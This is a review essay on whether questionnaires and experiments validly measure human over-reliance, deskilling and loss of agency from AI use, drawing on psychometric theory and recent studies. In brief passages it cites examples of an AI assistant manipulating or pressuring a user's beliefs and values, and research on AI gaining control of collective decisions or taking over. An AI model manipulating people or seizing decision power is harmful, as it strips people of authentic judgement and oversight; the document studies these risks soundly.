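# Construct validity of measures of human agency erosion from AI use

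## The three harms and how a measure is tested

People who work with AI systems may accept the systems' mistakes, lose abilities they used to have, or stop forming their own judgements. Researchers call these harms over-reliance, deskilling and loss of agency. They try to measure them with questionnaires, experiments in which people decide whether to take an AI's advice, tests that people take without the tool, and records of real use. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended concept. Researchers have not yet established whether scores for these three harms reflect three separate things, one general thing, or something else, such as how much a person uses AI.

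Hospitals and other organisations often count on a person to catch an AI system's errors, so someone has to judge whether that person still can. An "over-reliance" score is of little help in making that judgement if it mostly measures hours of use.

A radiologist who reads chest scans with an AI system that marks suspected tumours signs off a scan that the system has wrongly cleared. She would have found the tumour if she had read the scan alone, so she has over-relied on the system but her skill is intact. A colleague has let the system do the first search for six years and now misses small tumours when he reads unaided. He knows this and passes every doubtful scan to a second reader rather than take the system's word, so he has lost skill without over-relying. Another radiologist feels in control and would say that her decisions are her own, but she defers to the system almost every time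 it disagrees with her reading.

### The harms, trust and amount of use

Over-reliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, pairs it with under-reliance, which is rejecting output that is right. A person who avoids both relies appropriately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts handing over a task that one should have kept. Under both definitions, over-reliance is a behavior, regardless of how the person feels about the system.

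Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had, and it shows as worse performance without the tool. Evidence for it must therefore compare that performance with an earlier level of skill. A trainee who has read scans with AI since the first week and cannot read them without it has failed to acquire the skill, not lost it. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish deskilling from following an incorrect AI diagnosis by time scale, since a doctor can do the latter today, while diagnostic ability takes years to decline.

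Agency is the capacity to form one's own judgements and goals and to act on them effectively. Skill does not guarantee agency, because a doctor may read scans superbly and still have no say in the outcome if the hospital forbids overriding the system. The sense of agency, which is the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their effects, does not guarantee it either, because a radiologist can feel in charge while deferring to the system.

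Trust is an attitude towards a system, and it can exist without reliance, just as reliance can exist without trust. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or may trust it highly because it tends to agree with them, without having evaluated its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. A radiologist with ninety scans left to read may accept the system's markings despite having a low opinion of them.

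Amount of use is an even worse proxy for over-reliance. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, cite annual surveys in which the share of UK undergraduates using AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026. When nearly all students use AI, knowing that a student uses it doesn't show whether they check every paragraph or hand the work in unread. Hours of use vary more between users, but they don't show whether someone checks the output either. A radiologist who uses AI on every scan and catches each of its errors uses it heavily without over-relying on it.

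### What it takes to validate a measure

Anyone who knows the right answer can observe a single act of over-reliance, but a radiologist's general tendency to over-rely must be inferred from many such acts or from her answers to questions about herself. Psychologists call an inferred attribute like this a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how researchers can defend a claim to measure a construct. When an agreed criterion exists, such as later performance at work, an employer can validate a block-handling test simply by correlating its scores with that criterion. Construct validation is needed when no criterion is good enough to define the quality being measured.

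Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is an imaginary test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variance, the spread in people's scores, that two measures have in common.) That figure supports a prediction about sweating, but it does not yet show that X measures proneness to anxiety, since ambitious students might sweat too. They therefore suppose that X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shock and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The positive correlations fit a theory of anxiety, and the near-zero ones count against the rival explanation that X measures academic ambition.

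They used the term "nomological network" for the set of laws, often rough ones, that tie constructs to each other and to things people can observe. The network for over-reliance might include the claims that it rises under time pressure and falls after a person has watched the system fail. A test cannot be said to measure its construct if its scores keep contradicting such expectations, or if the construct is too vague to produce any. People who hold different networks also cannot validate a test for one another. If one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, they will draw opposite conclusions about the test from the same evidence.

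Psychologists still disagree about what "valid" applies to. Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay (2025), in *Measuring Constructs*, count at least four usages. Some hold that a measure is valid if the attribute causes the differences in scores. Others apply the term to the scores' correlation with a criterion, to the interpretation of the scores, or to their use. Interpretation and use differ widely in the radiologist's case. A test of unaided reading might well justify the conclusion that a doctor has lost skill but be poor grounds for concluding that the hospital will catch the system's errors, because that also depends on workload, second readers and permission to override.

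A measure's scores must first be reliable, meaning consistent across occasions, across the items of a scale, or across raters. Hoyle and colleagues describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient, because a measure can consistently measure the wrong construct. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may even lower validity. For example, answers to ten rewordings of "I feel lost without AI" would agree with each other almost perfectly but miss most of what people mean by dependence.

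Poor reliability also shrinks correlations, by a known amount. In 2020 Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, used the standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Two measures with reliabilities of .90 and .40 should correlate at only about .60 even if the constructs behind them are identical.

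Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among a set of items. For example, a researcher might give several hundred people thirty items and correlate every item with every other. If items about accepting AI answers correlate strongly with each other, and so do items about lost skill, but the two sets correlate only weakly, two factors will fit better than one. An item's loading is the strength of its relationship to a factor. A general factor is one on which all the items load.

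Factor analysis can show that tests share a factor, but researchers have to interpret what that factor is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities share a factor, and who calls it the manipulation of words. If a block puzzle with mimed instructions then also loads heavily on the factor, that interpretation becomes doubtful. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) discusses a real case that bears directly on the idea of one general AI harm. The data came from tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each in a verbal and a pictorial form. The psychologist P. E. Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, and knowledge specific to mechanics or to electricity for only about 11%. Nobody could tell from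 those data whether the general factor reflected practical competence from time spent in workshops, the multiple-choice format, or differences in how hard people tried.

### The trait-by-method matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, in the same people. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that scores vary with both. Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait, while discriminant validity means that measures of different traits can be told apart. They required both, because a test can fail by correlating too highly with a measure it should differ from. Two scores can correlate because they come from the same kind of instrument, which is called common method variance.

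One of their examples concerns schoolchildren. Classmates rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test produced scores for the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78. Children who thought well of a classmate seem to have rated him highly on every trait. The peer rating and the association test of the same trait never correlated above .16. The association test was also unreliable, with coefficients between .28 and .42, but correcting for this with the formula above raises the highest same-trait correlation, .16 for school drive, only to about .28.

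Researchers disagree about how much method usually contributes. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) summarises seven meta-analytic studies of such matrices. On average, traits accounted for 41% of the variance and methods for 24%, and most of the rest was random error. Other researchers think the problem is exaggerated, and some have called it an urban legend, but 24% of the variance is hard to dismiss. Podsakoff and colleagues have long been involved in this dispute, though they accept that a shared method can deflate a correlation as well as inflate it.

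The matrix below applies the method to the three AI harms, using invented figures. Two hundred radiologists fill in questionnaires on over-reliance, lost skill and lost agency. They also take three behavioural tests, which measure how often they accept errors planted in the system's output, how much their unaided reading has worsened since an earlier test, and how often they drop their own plan for a case when the system proposes another. Higher scores mean more harm. Figures in parentheses are reliabilities, and bold figures are correlations between the questionnaire and the behavioural test for the same harm.

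| | Questionnaire: over-reliance | Questionnaire: lost skill | Questionnaire: lost agency | Test: over-reliance | Test: lost skill | Test: lost agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: over-reliance | (.85) | | | | | |
| Questionnaire: lost skill | .60 | (.85) | | | | |
| Questionnaire: lost agency | .60 | .60 | (.85) | | | |
| Test: over-reliance | **.20** | .15 | .15 | (.50) | | |
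| Test: lost skill | .15 | **.20** | .15 | .10 | (.50) | |
| Test: lost agency | .15 | .15 | **.20** | .10 | .10 | (.50) |

The bold cells, which correlate the questionnaire and test for each harm, make it hard to conclude from the questionnaires alone that the three harms occur together or reflect a general factor of AI dependence. Campbell and Fiske require these correlations to be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further study. With 200 people, a correlation of .20 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it means that the questionnaire and test share only 4% of their variance. The correlations should also exceed those between different harms measured by different methods. They do so by .05, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample of this size.

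A questionnaire on over-reliance ought to correlate more strongly with a test of over-reliance than with questionnaires about other harms. Here it correlates .20 with the test and .60 with the other questionnaires. The scores therefore reflect the method more than the trait, because the particular harm affects the radiologists' answers less than whatever those answers have in common, such as candour, mood, a general opinion of AI or a preference for the middle of the scale. Campbell and Fiske also check the pattern of correlations. If lost skill and lost agency are the most closely related pair among the questionnaires, they should be the most closely related pair among the tests as well. The invented figures are too uniform to show this, but real data would not be.

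Low reliability does not explain this result, although Campbell and Fiske warned that it can produce similar ones. After correction for unreliability, the questionnaires correlate at about .71 with each other and at about .31 with the matching tests. For a true correlation of .71 to appear as an observed .20, the tests' reliabilities would have to be below .10.

Dang and colleagues report average correlations of 0 to .20 between questionnaires and behavioural tests of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. The correlations are low partly because experimenters favour tasks that produce the same effect in nearly everyone, so scores differ little between people. They can stay low even after correcting for reliability. The two kinds of instrument also measure different things. Questionnaires record how people think they usually behave, while tests measure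 what people can do when they try, in an odd and tightly structured situation. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* adds that the instruments differ in time scale, since a laboratory session samples behaviour briefly, while even a questionnaire about the past four weeks covers a much longer period.

Correlations of about .20 between questionnaires and behavioural tests do not by themselves show that the questionnaires are invalid. When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske advise the researcher to consider three explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing and takes a different form in each setting. The behavioural test is not automatically the more accurate measure. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and that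 it later replaced that sense as the standard.

Names make such disagreements easy to miss. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, trace two errors back to the early twentieth century. The jingle fallacy is giving one name to different things, and the jangle fallacy is giving different names to one thing. A weak correlation in a bold cell may indicate jingle. Strong correlations between differently named harms suggest jangle, provided they remain strong when the harms are measured by different methods. In research on AI, the word "reliance" may be an example of jingle. Raees and Papangelis judge reliance by whether the advice was correct. Hossain and Nawmi use a scale that leaves out correctness, on the reasonable ground that an essay has no single right answer, so a student could score high on one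 measure and low on the other.

Campbell and Fiske found few full matrices. Most studies had measured one trait by two methods, or several traits by one method, and either kind of partial matrix tends to make the measures look more valid than they are. A survey that contains three AI questionnaires fills only the upper left of the table, and a decision experiment alone fills a single cell at the lower right. For the measures of over-reliance, deskilling and agency, we need to establish which of these cells researchers have filled, and with what numbers.

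## Why separate harms could look like one

Suppose a survey finds that the same people accept AI errors, report lost skill and report lost agency. The three harms might be separate but often happen to the same people. They might all be signs of one tendency to hand over judgement. Each might cause the next. Or they might share only a common cause, such as heavy use of AI. These explanations call for different remedies, and researchers cannot tell them apart from one survey, however many people answer it.

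### Separate harms

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, make the clearest conceptual case for separation. To study disempowerment in conversations with the AI assistant Claude, they define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above a forest she would otherwise protect. Or she might run short of time and let the assistant draft a public comment that misstates her position. In that last case she is disempowered without having lost any ability, because she could have written an accurate comment herself.

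People can also lose a skill without being disempowered. A sailor who gets GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars, but Sharma and colleagues do not count him as disempowered, because he still knows where he is and can go where he likes. Nor do they count it as disempowering when children defer to parents or adults choose to cede authority, unless this leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions at odds with the person's own values. They also separate disempowerment from loss of agency, because someone can act effectively on values that another person has forced on her. That argument uses "agency" to mean only effective action. If agency includes forming one's own goals, she has lost part of it.

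Losing a skill is disempowering, however, if a person needs it to perceive accurately, judge authentically or act on her values. This hardly applies to a sailor with a working GPS, but it applies to most of a radiologist's work, because she finds out that the AI system is wrong by reading the scan herself. Lost skill and lost agency are therefore harder to separate in people who oversee AI than the sailor's case suggests. Even if one harm can occur without the other, that doesn't show how often it does in practice.

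Agency can fall even while everyone's skills and habits stay the same. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models the agency of groups using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members to settle the choice.

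Take a hospital panel of five doctors who decide by majority. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition. The model has three pathways by which AI could erode their agency:

- **Disenfranchisement:** the hospital automates some of the doctors out of the decision, and fewer people have a say.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain votes. If two systems replace two of the doctors, ten different trios can still carry a decision, but only one of them is entirely human.
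- **Agenda control:** all five doctors keep their votes, but an AI system determines which treatments reach them.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In their model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This could happen without any doctor getting worse at reading scans or accepting a single error, so a questionnaire about each doctor's own habits would miss it. Skill matters later. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that people who had lost control might no longer have the expertise to take it back, even if they got the chance.

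### One tendency to hand over judgement

The case for a single tendency rests on cognitive surrender, which Shaw and Nave (2026) define in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* as adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing a discrete task to a tool such as a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the second experiment, people without a time limit who opened the chat followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice (74.6% versus 80.3% of the time).

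If someone habitually works that way, all three harms could follow. She would accept errors today, lose her skills over the years because she never practises, and gradually adopt the system's opinions. Across the three studies, surrender was greater among people with more trust in AI, lower fluid intelligence and a lower need for cognition, which is the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. This is roughly what one would expect if surrender were a stable disposition.

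A survey could miss such a disposition even if it is real. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who gave up their judgement over what the AI was doing and felt disconnected from their work. This emerged only in open answers and focus groups, not in the closed survey items.

Shaw and Nave measured only one of the three harms, and other studies find people behaving less consistently. A general tendency to hand over judgement should affect both asking for advice and accepting it. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, trust in AI did predict both. But *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people's beliefs about AI predicted how often they asked for advice but were largely unrelated to how much they relied on it. Participants rated their beliefs after the task, which may have affected the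 ratings. Reluctance to think, or low need for cognition, is also an unreliable predictor. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a favourable attitude to AI predicted using it on a task (coefficient 0.26), but need for cognition was not a significant predictor (−0.07).

### A chain from reliance to lost skill

Third, distinct harms may reinforce one another. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a "Delegation Feedback Loop" in which people delegate more as AI improves, practise less, lose capacity and then delegate still more. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, attributes deskilling to repeated automation bias, though it adds that each act of delegation may be reasonable. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, since automation bias involves making errors.

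Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn the loop into two equations:

change in skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

Here θ is the person's skill and a is the AI's, both from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates. Δ sets how strongly skill decays through disuse, and κ sets how fast habits adjust. In the first equation, practice on the remaining tasks raises skill and disuse lowers it. The squared terms in the second equation are the expected losses from working alone and from using the AI, so delegation grows whenever the AI performs better.

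If p never changes, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. Someone who always delegates 30% of tasks, with Δ at 2, ends up with skill of about .54. If delegation instead responds to performance, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation. When Δ is 2 and the AI and the person both start with skill of .5, she eventually loses all her skill if she starts by delegating slightly more than a third of her tasks, and reaches full skill if she starts slightly below a third. Better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to a total loss of skill.

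If most people had already settled at one of the two outcomes, lost skill and delegation would correlate almost perfectly. Factor analysis would then find a single factor, even though the two are separate variables in the model, each with its own equation.

In this model, people delegate more when the AI does better than they do, which looks sensible at the time, but they still lose skill. This delegation is not over-reliance, so the first link in the chain could be ordinary use without excessive trust.

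Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, couple skill and delegation in a similar way. In their simulations, skill collapses once AI reaches a threshold of roughly 85% of expert human performance. Removing the AI afterwards barely helps, because relearning depends on having some skill left. Their evidence is weaker than their conclusions suggest. They adjusted a forgetting rate to match one figure from each of four fields (education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation), and they acknowledge that this leaves zero degrees of freedom, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. They also fitted school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but those scores end in 2022, too early to show much about generative AI.

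*The Cognitive Divergence* concedes that nobody has yet followed people around the whole loop. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) adds that the early AI studies are cross-sectional or short-term and do not establish a decline that persists after the assistance ends. The link to agency is weaker still, because neither pair of equations includes a variable for agency. *Brainrot* (2026) lists three interconnected effects of over-reliance: loss of agency over skills, loss of independent ability and loss of the sense that mastery is worthwhile. This description would fit a single tendency equally well.

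### A common cause and no shared harm

The explanation that implies the least harm from AI is that the scores correlate because something else affects all of them. For example, a radiologist who was never good at reading scans would do badly on an unaided test, miss the system's errors because she cannot recognise them, and feel that the system is in charge. She would score high on all three harms on her first day with the tool, before it could have affected her.

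Amount of use could have the same effect. A heavy user has more chances to accept an error, gets less unaided practice, and is more likely to agree with almost any questionnaire item about depending on AI. Use might do real damage in several separate ways, or it might only raise the scores, but the correlation among the scores would not be evidence of a shared harm in either case. Attitudes could also have this effect. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites research in which students with less confidence in their abilities rely more on AI, and more trusting students follow its advice more readily.

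### What one survey can show

Suppose that amount of use is the only thing connecting the three scores, and that its effects on over-reliance, lost skill and lost agency are .8, .7 and .6 on a standardised scale. The correlation between any two scores is then the product of their paths:

- over-reliance and lost skill: .8 × .7 = .56
- over-reliance and lost agency: .8 × .6 = .48
- lost skill and lost agency: .7 × .6 = .42

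A researcher who ran a factor analysis without asking about hours of use would find one factor, with loadings of .8, .7 and .6. The one-factor model would fit exactly, and the factor would account for about half of the variance. The researcher might well name the factor "AI dependence", although it would actually be hours of use.

Now suppose there is no common cause. Over-reliance produces lost skill, which in turn produces lost agency, and each path is .6. Neighbouring scores then correlate at .60, and the two ends of the chain correlate at .6 × .6 = .36. One factor reproduces these correlations too. With three scores, the square of a score's loading equals the product of its two correlations divided by the remaining correlation. For lost skill that is .60 × .60 / .36 = 1, so its loading is 1.0 and the "general factor" is the same thing as lost skill. The other two scores have loadings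 of .6.

A loading of 1.0 should make a researcher suspicious, because no real score is free of error. But measurement error also lowers the loading, which makes the problem harder to notice. If each score has a reliability of .80, the correlations shrink to .48, .48 and about .29, and the loadings become .54, .89 and .54, which look like those of an ordinary factor with one good indicator.

In both examples, the one-factor model fits exactly because it has three loadings to adjust and only three correlations to match. With three scores, it can fit any set of positive correlations in which none is smaller than the product of the other two. Writing more questions for each harm doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher then gets three factors, one per harm, and a general factor above them again has only three correlations to match. Measuring a fourth harm would help distinguish a chain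 from a single factor, which cannot reproduce the correlations in a chain of four, but it would not help distinguish amount of use from a general factor, because both produce the same pattern of correlations with any number of scores.

The correlations also don't show the direction of a causal chain. They would still be .60, .60 and .36 if lost agency led to lost skill, which then led to over-reliance, or if lost skill caused both of the others.

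Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*. They surveyed 299 students once and fitted a model in which trust in AI increases routine use (a path of .64) and use reduces reflection (−.66). They acknowledge that their data can show only association. Students who dislike reflecting might equally take up AI more and come to trust it. The paper also reports ratios that estimate how strongly two constructs correlate, ignoring sign, once measurement error is removed. These are .73 for trust and use, .81 for use and reflection, and .84 for trust and reflection. If trust affected reflection only through use, the last figure should be about .58. Something else connects the two, and liking for technology is an obvious candidate. The model controls for its influence on use, but its ratio with reflection is .82.

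### Factors and indexes

A factor can fit the data well without being a cause. In a factor model, the construct is supposed to produce its indicators, as an infection produces both fever and a cough. Choudhuri and colleagues say of their own scales that a change in the construct should show up in its indicators. The indicators should therefore correlate, and a researcher can drop weak ones, as this team did with two, without changing what the scale measures.

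In an index, by contrast, the components make up the score, as income, education and occupation make up a measure of social class. They need not correlate, and removing one changes what the index means. Disempowerment as Sharma and colleagues define it resembles an index, because any one of false beliefs, inauthentic values or misaligned actions is enough. Such a measure could be valid despite low internal consistency, and high consistency would not be evidence of a single underlying cause.

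The difference matters when someone has to act on a score. Two radiologists rated from 0 to 10 on over-reliance, lost skill and lost agency could both total 12, one with scores of 8, 2 and 2 and the other with 4, 4 and 4. If the total reflected a common cause, the same treatment might help both. If it is only a sum, it hides that the first radiologist accepts far too many errors but has lost little skill or agency. An index designed to flag any serious harm would do better to report each person's highest component, here 8 and 4.

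### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Researchers can control for use, measure the same people repeatedly, or change one outcome and see whether the others follow. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Among people with equal use | Over time | After an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate harms | Correlations may be weak | Each harm has its own course | One harm can change while the others stay put |
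| One tendency | Correlations remain, unless the tendency works only through use | The three scores rise and fall together, skill more slowly | Weakening the tendency reduces all three |
| Chain | Correlations remain | Earlier reliance predicts later skill loss, which predicts more reliance | Restoring practice improves skill first and reliance later |
| Common cause | Correlations vanish if use is the cause | Changes in use precede changes in every score | Reducing use lowers all three, but changing one score directly leaves the others alone |

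Controlling for use works only if the researcher measures use well. In the first numerical example, controlling for perfectly measured use would reduce all three correlations to zero. If people's reports of their use had a reliability of .50, correlations of .39, .32 and .27 would remain, and researchers could easily mistake them for a shared harm. Controlling for use could also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure, if people use AI heavily because they tend to hand over judgement.

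Repeated measurement can help show which change came first, provided that researchers measure the right things. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed problem-solvers over three waves, during which the share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. It interprets changes in their confidence in solving and checking problems as an erosion of skill, but confidence can fall while skill holds steady. Even if average skill fell as average reliance rose, the people who relied more on AI might not be the ones who lost more skill. To test that, researchers have to link each person's loss of skill to their earlier reliance.

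Interventions provide the strongest evidence, and Shaw and Nave's third experiment is a partial example. They paid about half the participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Rejection of faulty advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3% without a reliable change in confidence, so people can get much better at resisting errors without feeling more or less sure of their answers. But accuracy on puzzles without AI also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%. The payments and feedback seem to have improved people's thinking generally, not just reduced their deference to AI. Confidence is also not the same as agency, and a single session is too short to show whether people lose skill.

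An outcome that does not change after an intervention may be slow to change, or the test for it may be insensitive. A second intervention with the opposite result would be more convincing evidence of separate harms. For example, unaided practice might restore radiologists' skill but leave them accepting as many of the system's errors as before. Changing how people use AI while holding the amount of use constant would also test the common-cause explanation. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on later unaided exams, while students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did not. This difference is hard to explain by time spent with AI. However, Park and colleagues count the hints as a lower rate of delegation, and by that definition the hint group used AI less.

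## What the questionnaires ask

Researchers who survey people about AI often measure something other than what they set out to study. Most of their questionnaires produce a score for "AI dependence", a label that covers anything from habitually delegating work to feeling distressed when the tool is unavailable. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) examined what such scores contain in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies of problematic AI use selected from 1,664 records found in a July 2025 search. Nearly all the studies were surveys, and most questioned people only once. Seventeen came from China and 20 recruited college or university students, so they offer little evidence about people who check an AI system's work for a living, such as radiologists.

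### Definitions and items

Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies twice, first by how the researchers defined the problem and then by what their questionnaire items covered. They used three categories: behavioural addiction or compulsive use, emotional dependence (such as attachment to a chatbot), and cognitive over-reliance. They define cognitive over-reliance as replacing one's own thinking and skills with AI, which is broader than accepting wrong output. The table below counts the studies in each combination, with matches in bold.

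| How the study defined the problem | Addiction items | Cognitive over-reliance items | Emotional dependence items | Mixed, unclear or unavailable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction or compulsive use (15 studies) | **7** | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cognitive over-reliance (7) | 3 | **2** | 0 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence (6) | 4 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| No definition (5) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

One study in the top row measured both addiction and attachment, so it appears in two columns. Two others appear in two rows because they defined the problem in two ways.

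Of the seven studies about cognitive over-reliance, only two measured it, and three measured addiction instead. Only one of the six studies about emotional dependence measured it. Studies about addiction most often measured what they were about, but mainly because addiction items are common throughout the table. Of its 31 studies, 14 used addiction items, while six used items about cognitive over-reliance. Pooling the results of papers on "over-reliance" would therefore mix in findings about compulsive use.

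The counts depend on judgement, as Dagnino and colleagues acknowledge. Five studies used the same dependence scale, yet the classification puts them in three different columns, which may partly be because one of them also used a second scale. Recoding just two studies would give cognitive over-reliance a majority of matches. The exact fractions therefore matter less than how often addiction items appear in studies of something other than addiction.

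### Scales for phones, computers and fast food

The addiction items are so common because researchers took them from older questionnaires. Dagnino and colleagues trace them to scales for addiction to Facebook, WeChat, smartphones and computers, and for compulsive use of mobile apps. A study of AI friendship apps included seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another study used a scale for compulsive smartphone use and did not report adapting it.

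Adapting a scale can involve little more than replacing "smartphone" with "AI". Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*, gave 5,764 students five items derived from the Smartphone Addiction Scale. One reads "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence", and another is about trying and failing to spend less time on AI. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* surveyed workers using eight items from a short version of the same scale, including "I rely too much on AI".

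Hou and colleagues define dependence partly as using AI in place of deep thinking and creative work. But a student who hands every essay to a chatbot, feels fine about it and has never tried to stop would score low on both of the items above, while one who writes her own essays but can't stop chatting with an AI companion at night would score high. Hou and colleagues found that higher scores went with slightly lower self-reported creativity (a standardised coefficient of −0.165), and suggest that fewer opportunities to generate ideas could be the reason. Since their items are mainly about distress and self-control, anxious students who think poorly of their own creativity could produce the same result.

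Borrowing an established scale saves years of development and lets researchers compare AI with other technologies. Some people use AI compulsively, and several studies in the review found signs of tolerance and withdrawal. But researchers who borrow the criteria for addiction assume that heavy AI use resembles gambling or gaming, and they ought to test that assumption.

Questions about withdrawal are especially hard to interpret when people use AI for work. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning* quotes the item "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI". A radiologist might say the same about a scanner because the job requires one. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* criticises studies that simply adapt older technology scales, but its own definition of dependence, uncontrollable overuse that harms daily life, follows the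 model of technology addiction.

### Several things in one score

Newer scales cover more than addiction, but they often add everything together. The AI Dependence Scale, which Wu and colleagues developed with Chinese undergraduates, has 22 items in four groups. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives an example from each:

- emotional dependence: "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI"
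- functional dependence: "I delegate almost all my academic tasks to AI"
- cognitive dependence: "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first"
- loss of control: having tried to cut down but "never succeeded for long"

A student who delegates nearly everything to AI, gets no practice and isn't bothered by it can get the same total score as one who does her own work but feels uneasy without AI and might want help with her anxiety. Reporting the four groups separately avoids this problem, provided that the groups are distinct.

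Dagnino and colleagues found an even stranger mixture of items in a study of college students' learning, including "I often use ChatGPT involuntarily", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The last item describes a preference, which may be sensible if ChatGPT finds the information faster. Dagnino and colleagues call this adaptive delegation and compare it with relying on a calculator. They would count use as problematic only if it brings real impairment, loss of control or distress, and they want scales to measure those separately from how often people use AI. *Problematic reliance on generative AI among university students* comes closer to this standard because its items cover interference with independent work, but its single score also includes unease when AI is unavailable.

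Subscale names can also mislead. In addiction research, "functional dependence" means dependence that impairs a person's functioning. One scale in the review, which measures dependence on large language models, uses the same name for items that mostly reflect trust in the model's output. It puts the impairment items under "existential dependence". A reader who saw only the subscale scores could not notice this jingle fallacy.

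### Items that overlap with the outcome

A correlation between dependence and lost skill means little if the dependence scale includes items about lost skill. Psychologists call this contamination. Alqahtani (2026), in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, surveyed 227 students in Riyadh with nine items from the AI Dependence Scale. One item covered "perceived weakening of independent critical thinking", and others covered reduced confidence without AI and difficulty completing academic tasks without it. If a researcher correlated this score with a questionnaire on lost skill, part of the correlation would come from the overlap between the items.

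The size of the effect depends on how many items overlap. Take a dependence score that adds up n equally variable items, and suppose that k of them correlate r with the outcome while the rest do not correlate with it at all. If the items correlate ρ with each other, then:

correlation of the total with the outcome = k × r / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If the nine items on a dependence scale have an average correlation of .30 with each other (ρ), and each item that overlaps with lost skill has a correlation of .50 with it (r), one overlapping item produces a correlation of only about .09 between the scale and lost skill. Three overlapping items produce about .27, which is larger than the association with creativity that Hou and colleagues report. This correlation would arise even if nothing else about dependence was related to lost skill.

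In several scales, the overlap extends beyond a single item. *Generative AI as an External Cognitive Tool*, a study of students' ratings of their own creativity, uses a 12-item scale with three content areas, one of which is weakened independent thinking. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency*, six of the 15 dependency items form a subscale on the erosion of autonomy, including "People around me have commented that I can't work/think without AI". Using the total score to show that dependence goes with lost agency would assume much of the answer, because the score already includes lost autonomy. Dagnino and colleagues describe a Peruvian study that examined whether anxiety about AI predicts dependence on it, using a dependence scale that included items about AI anxiety.

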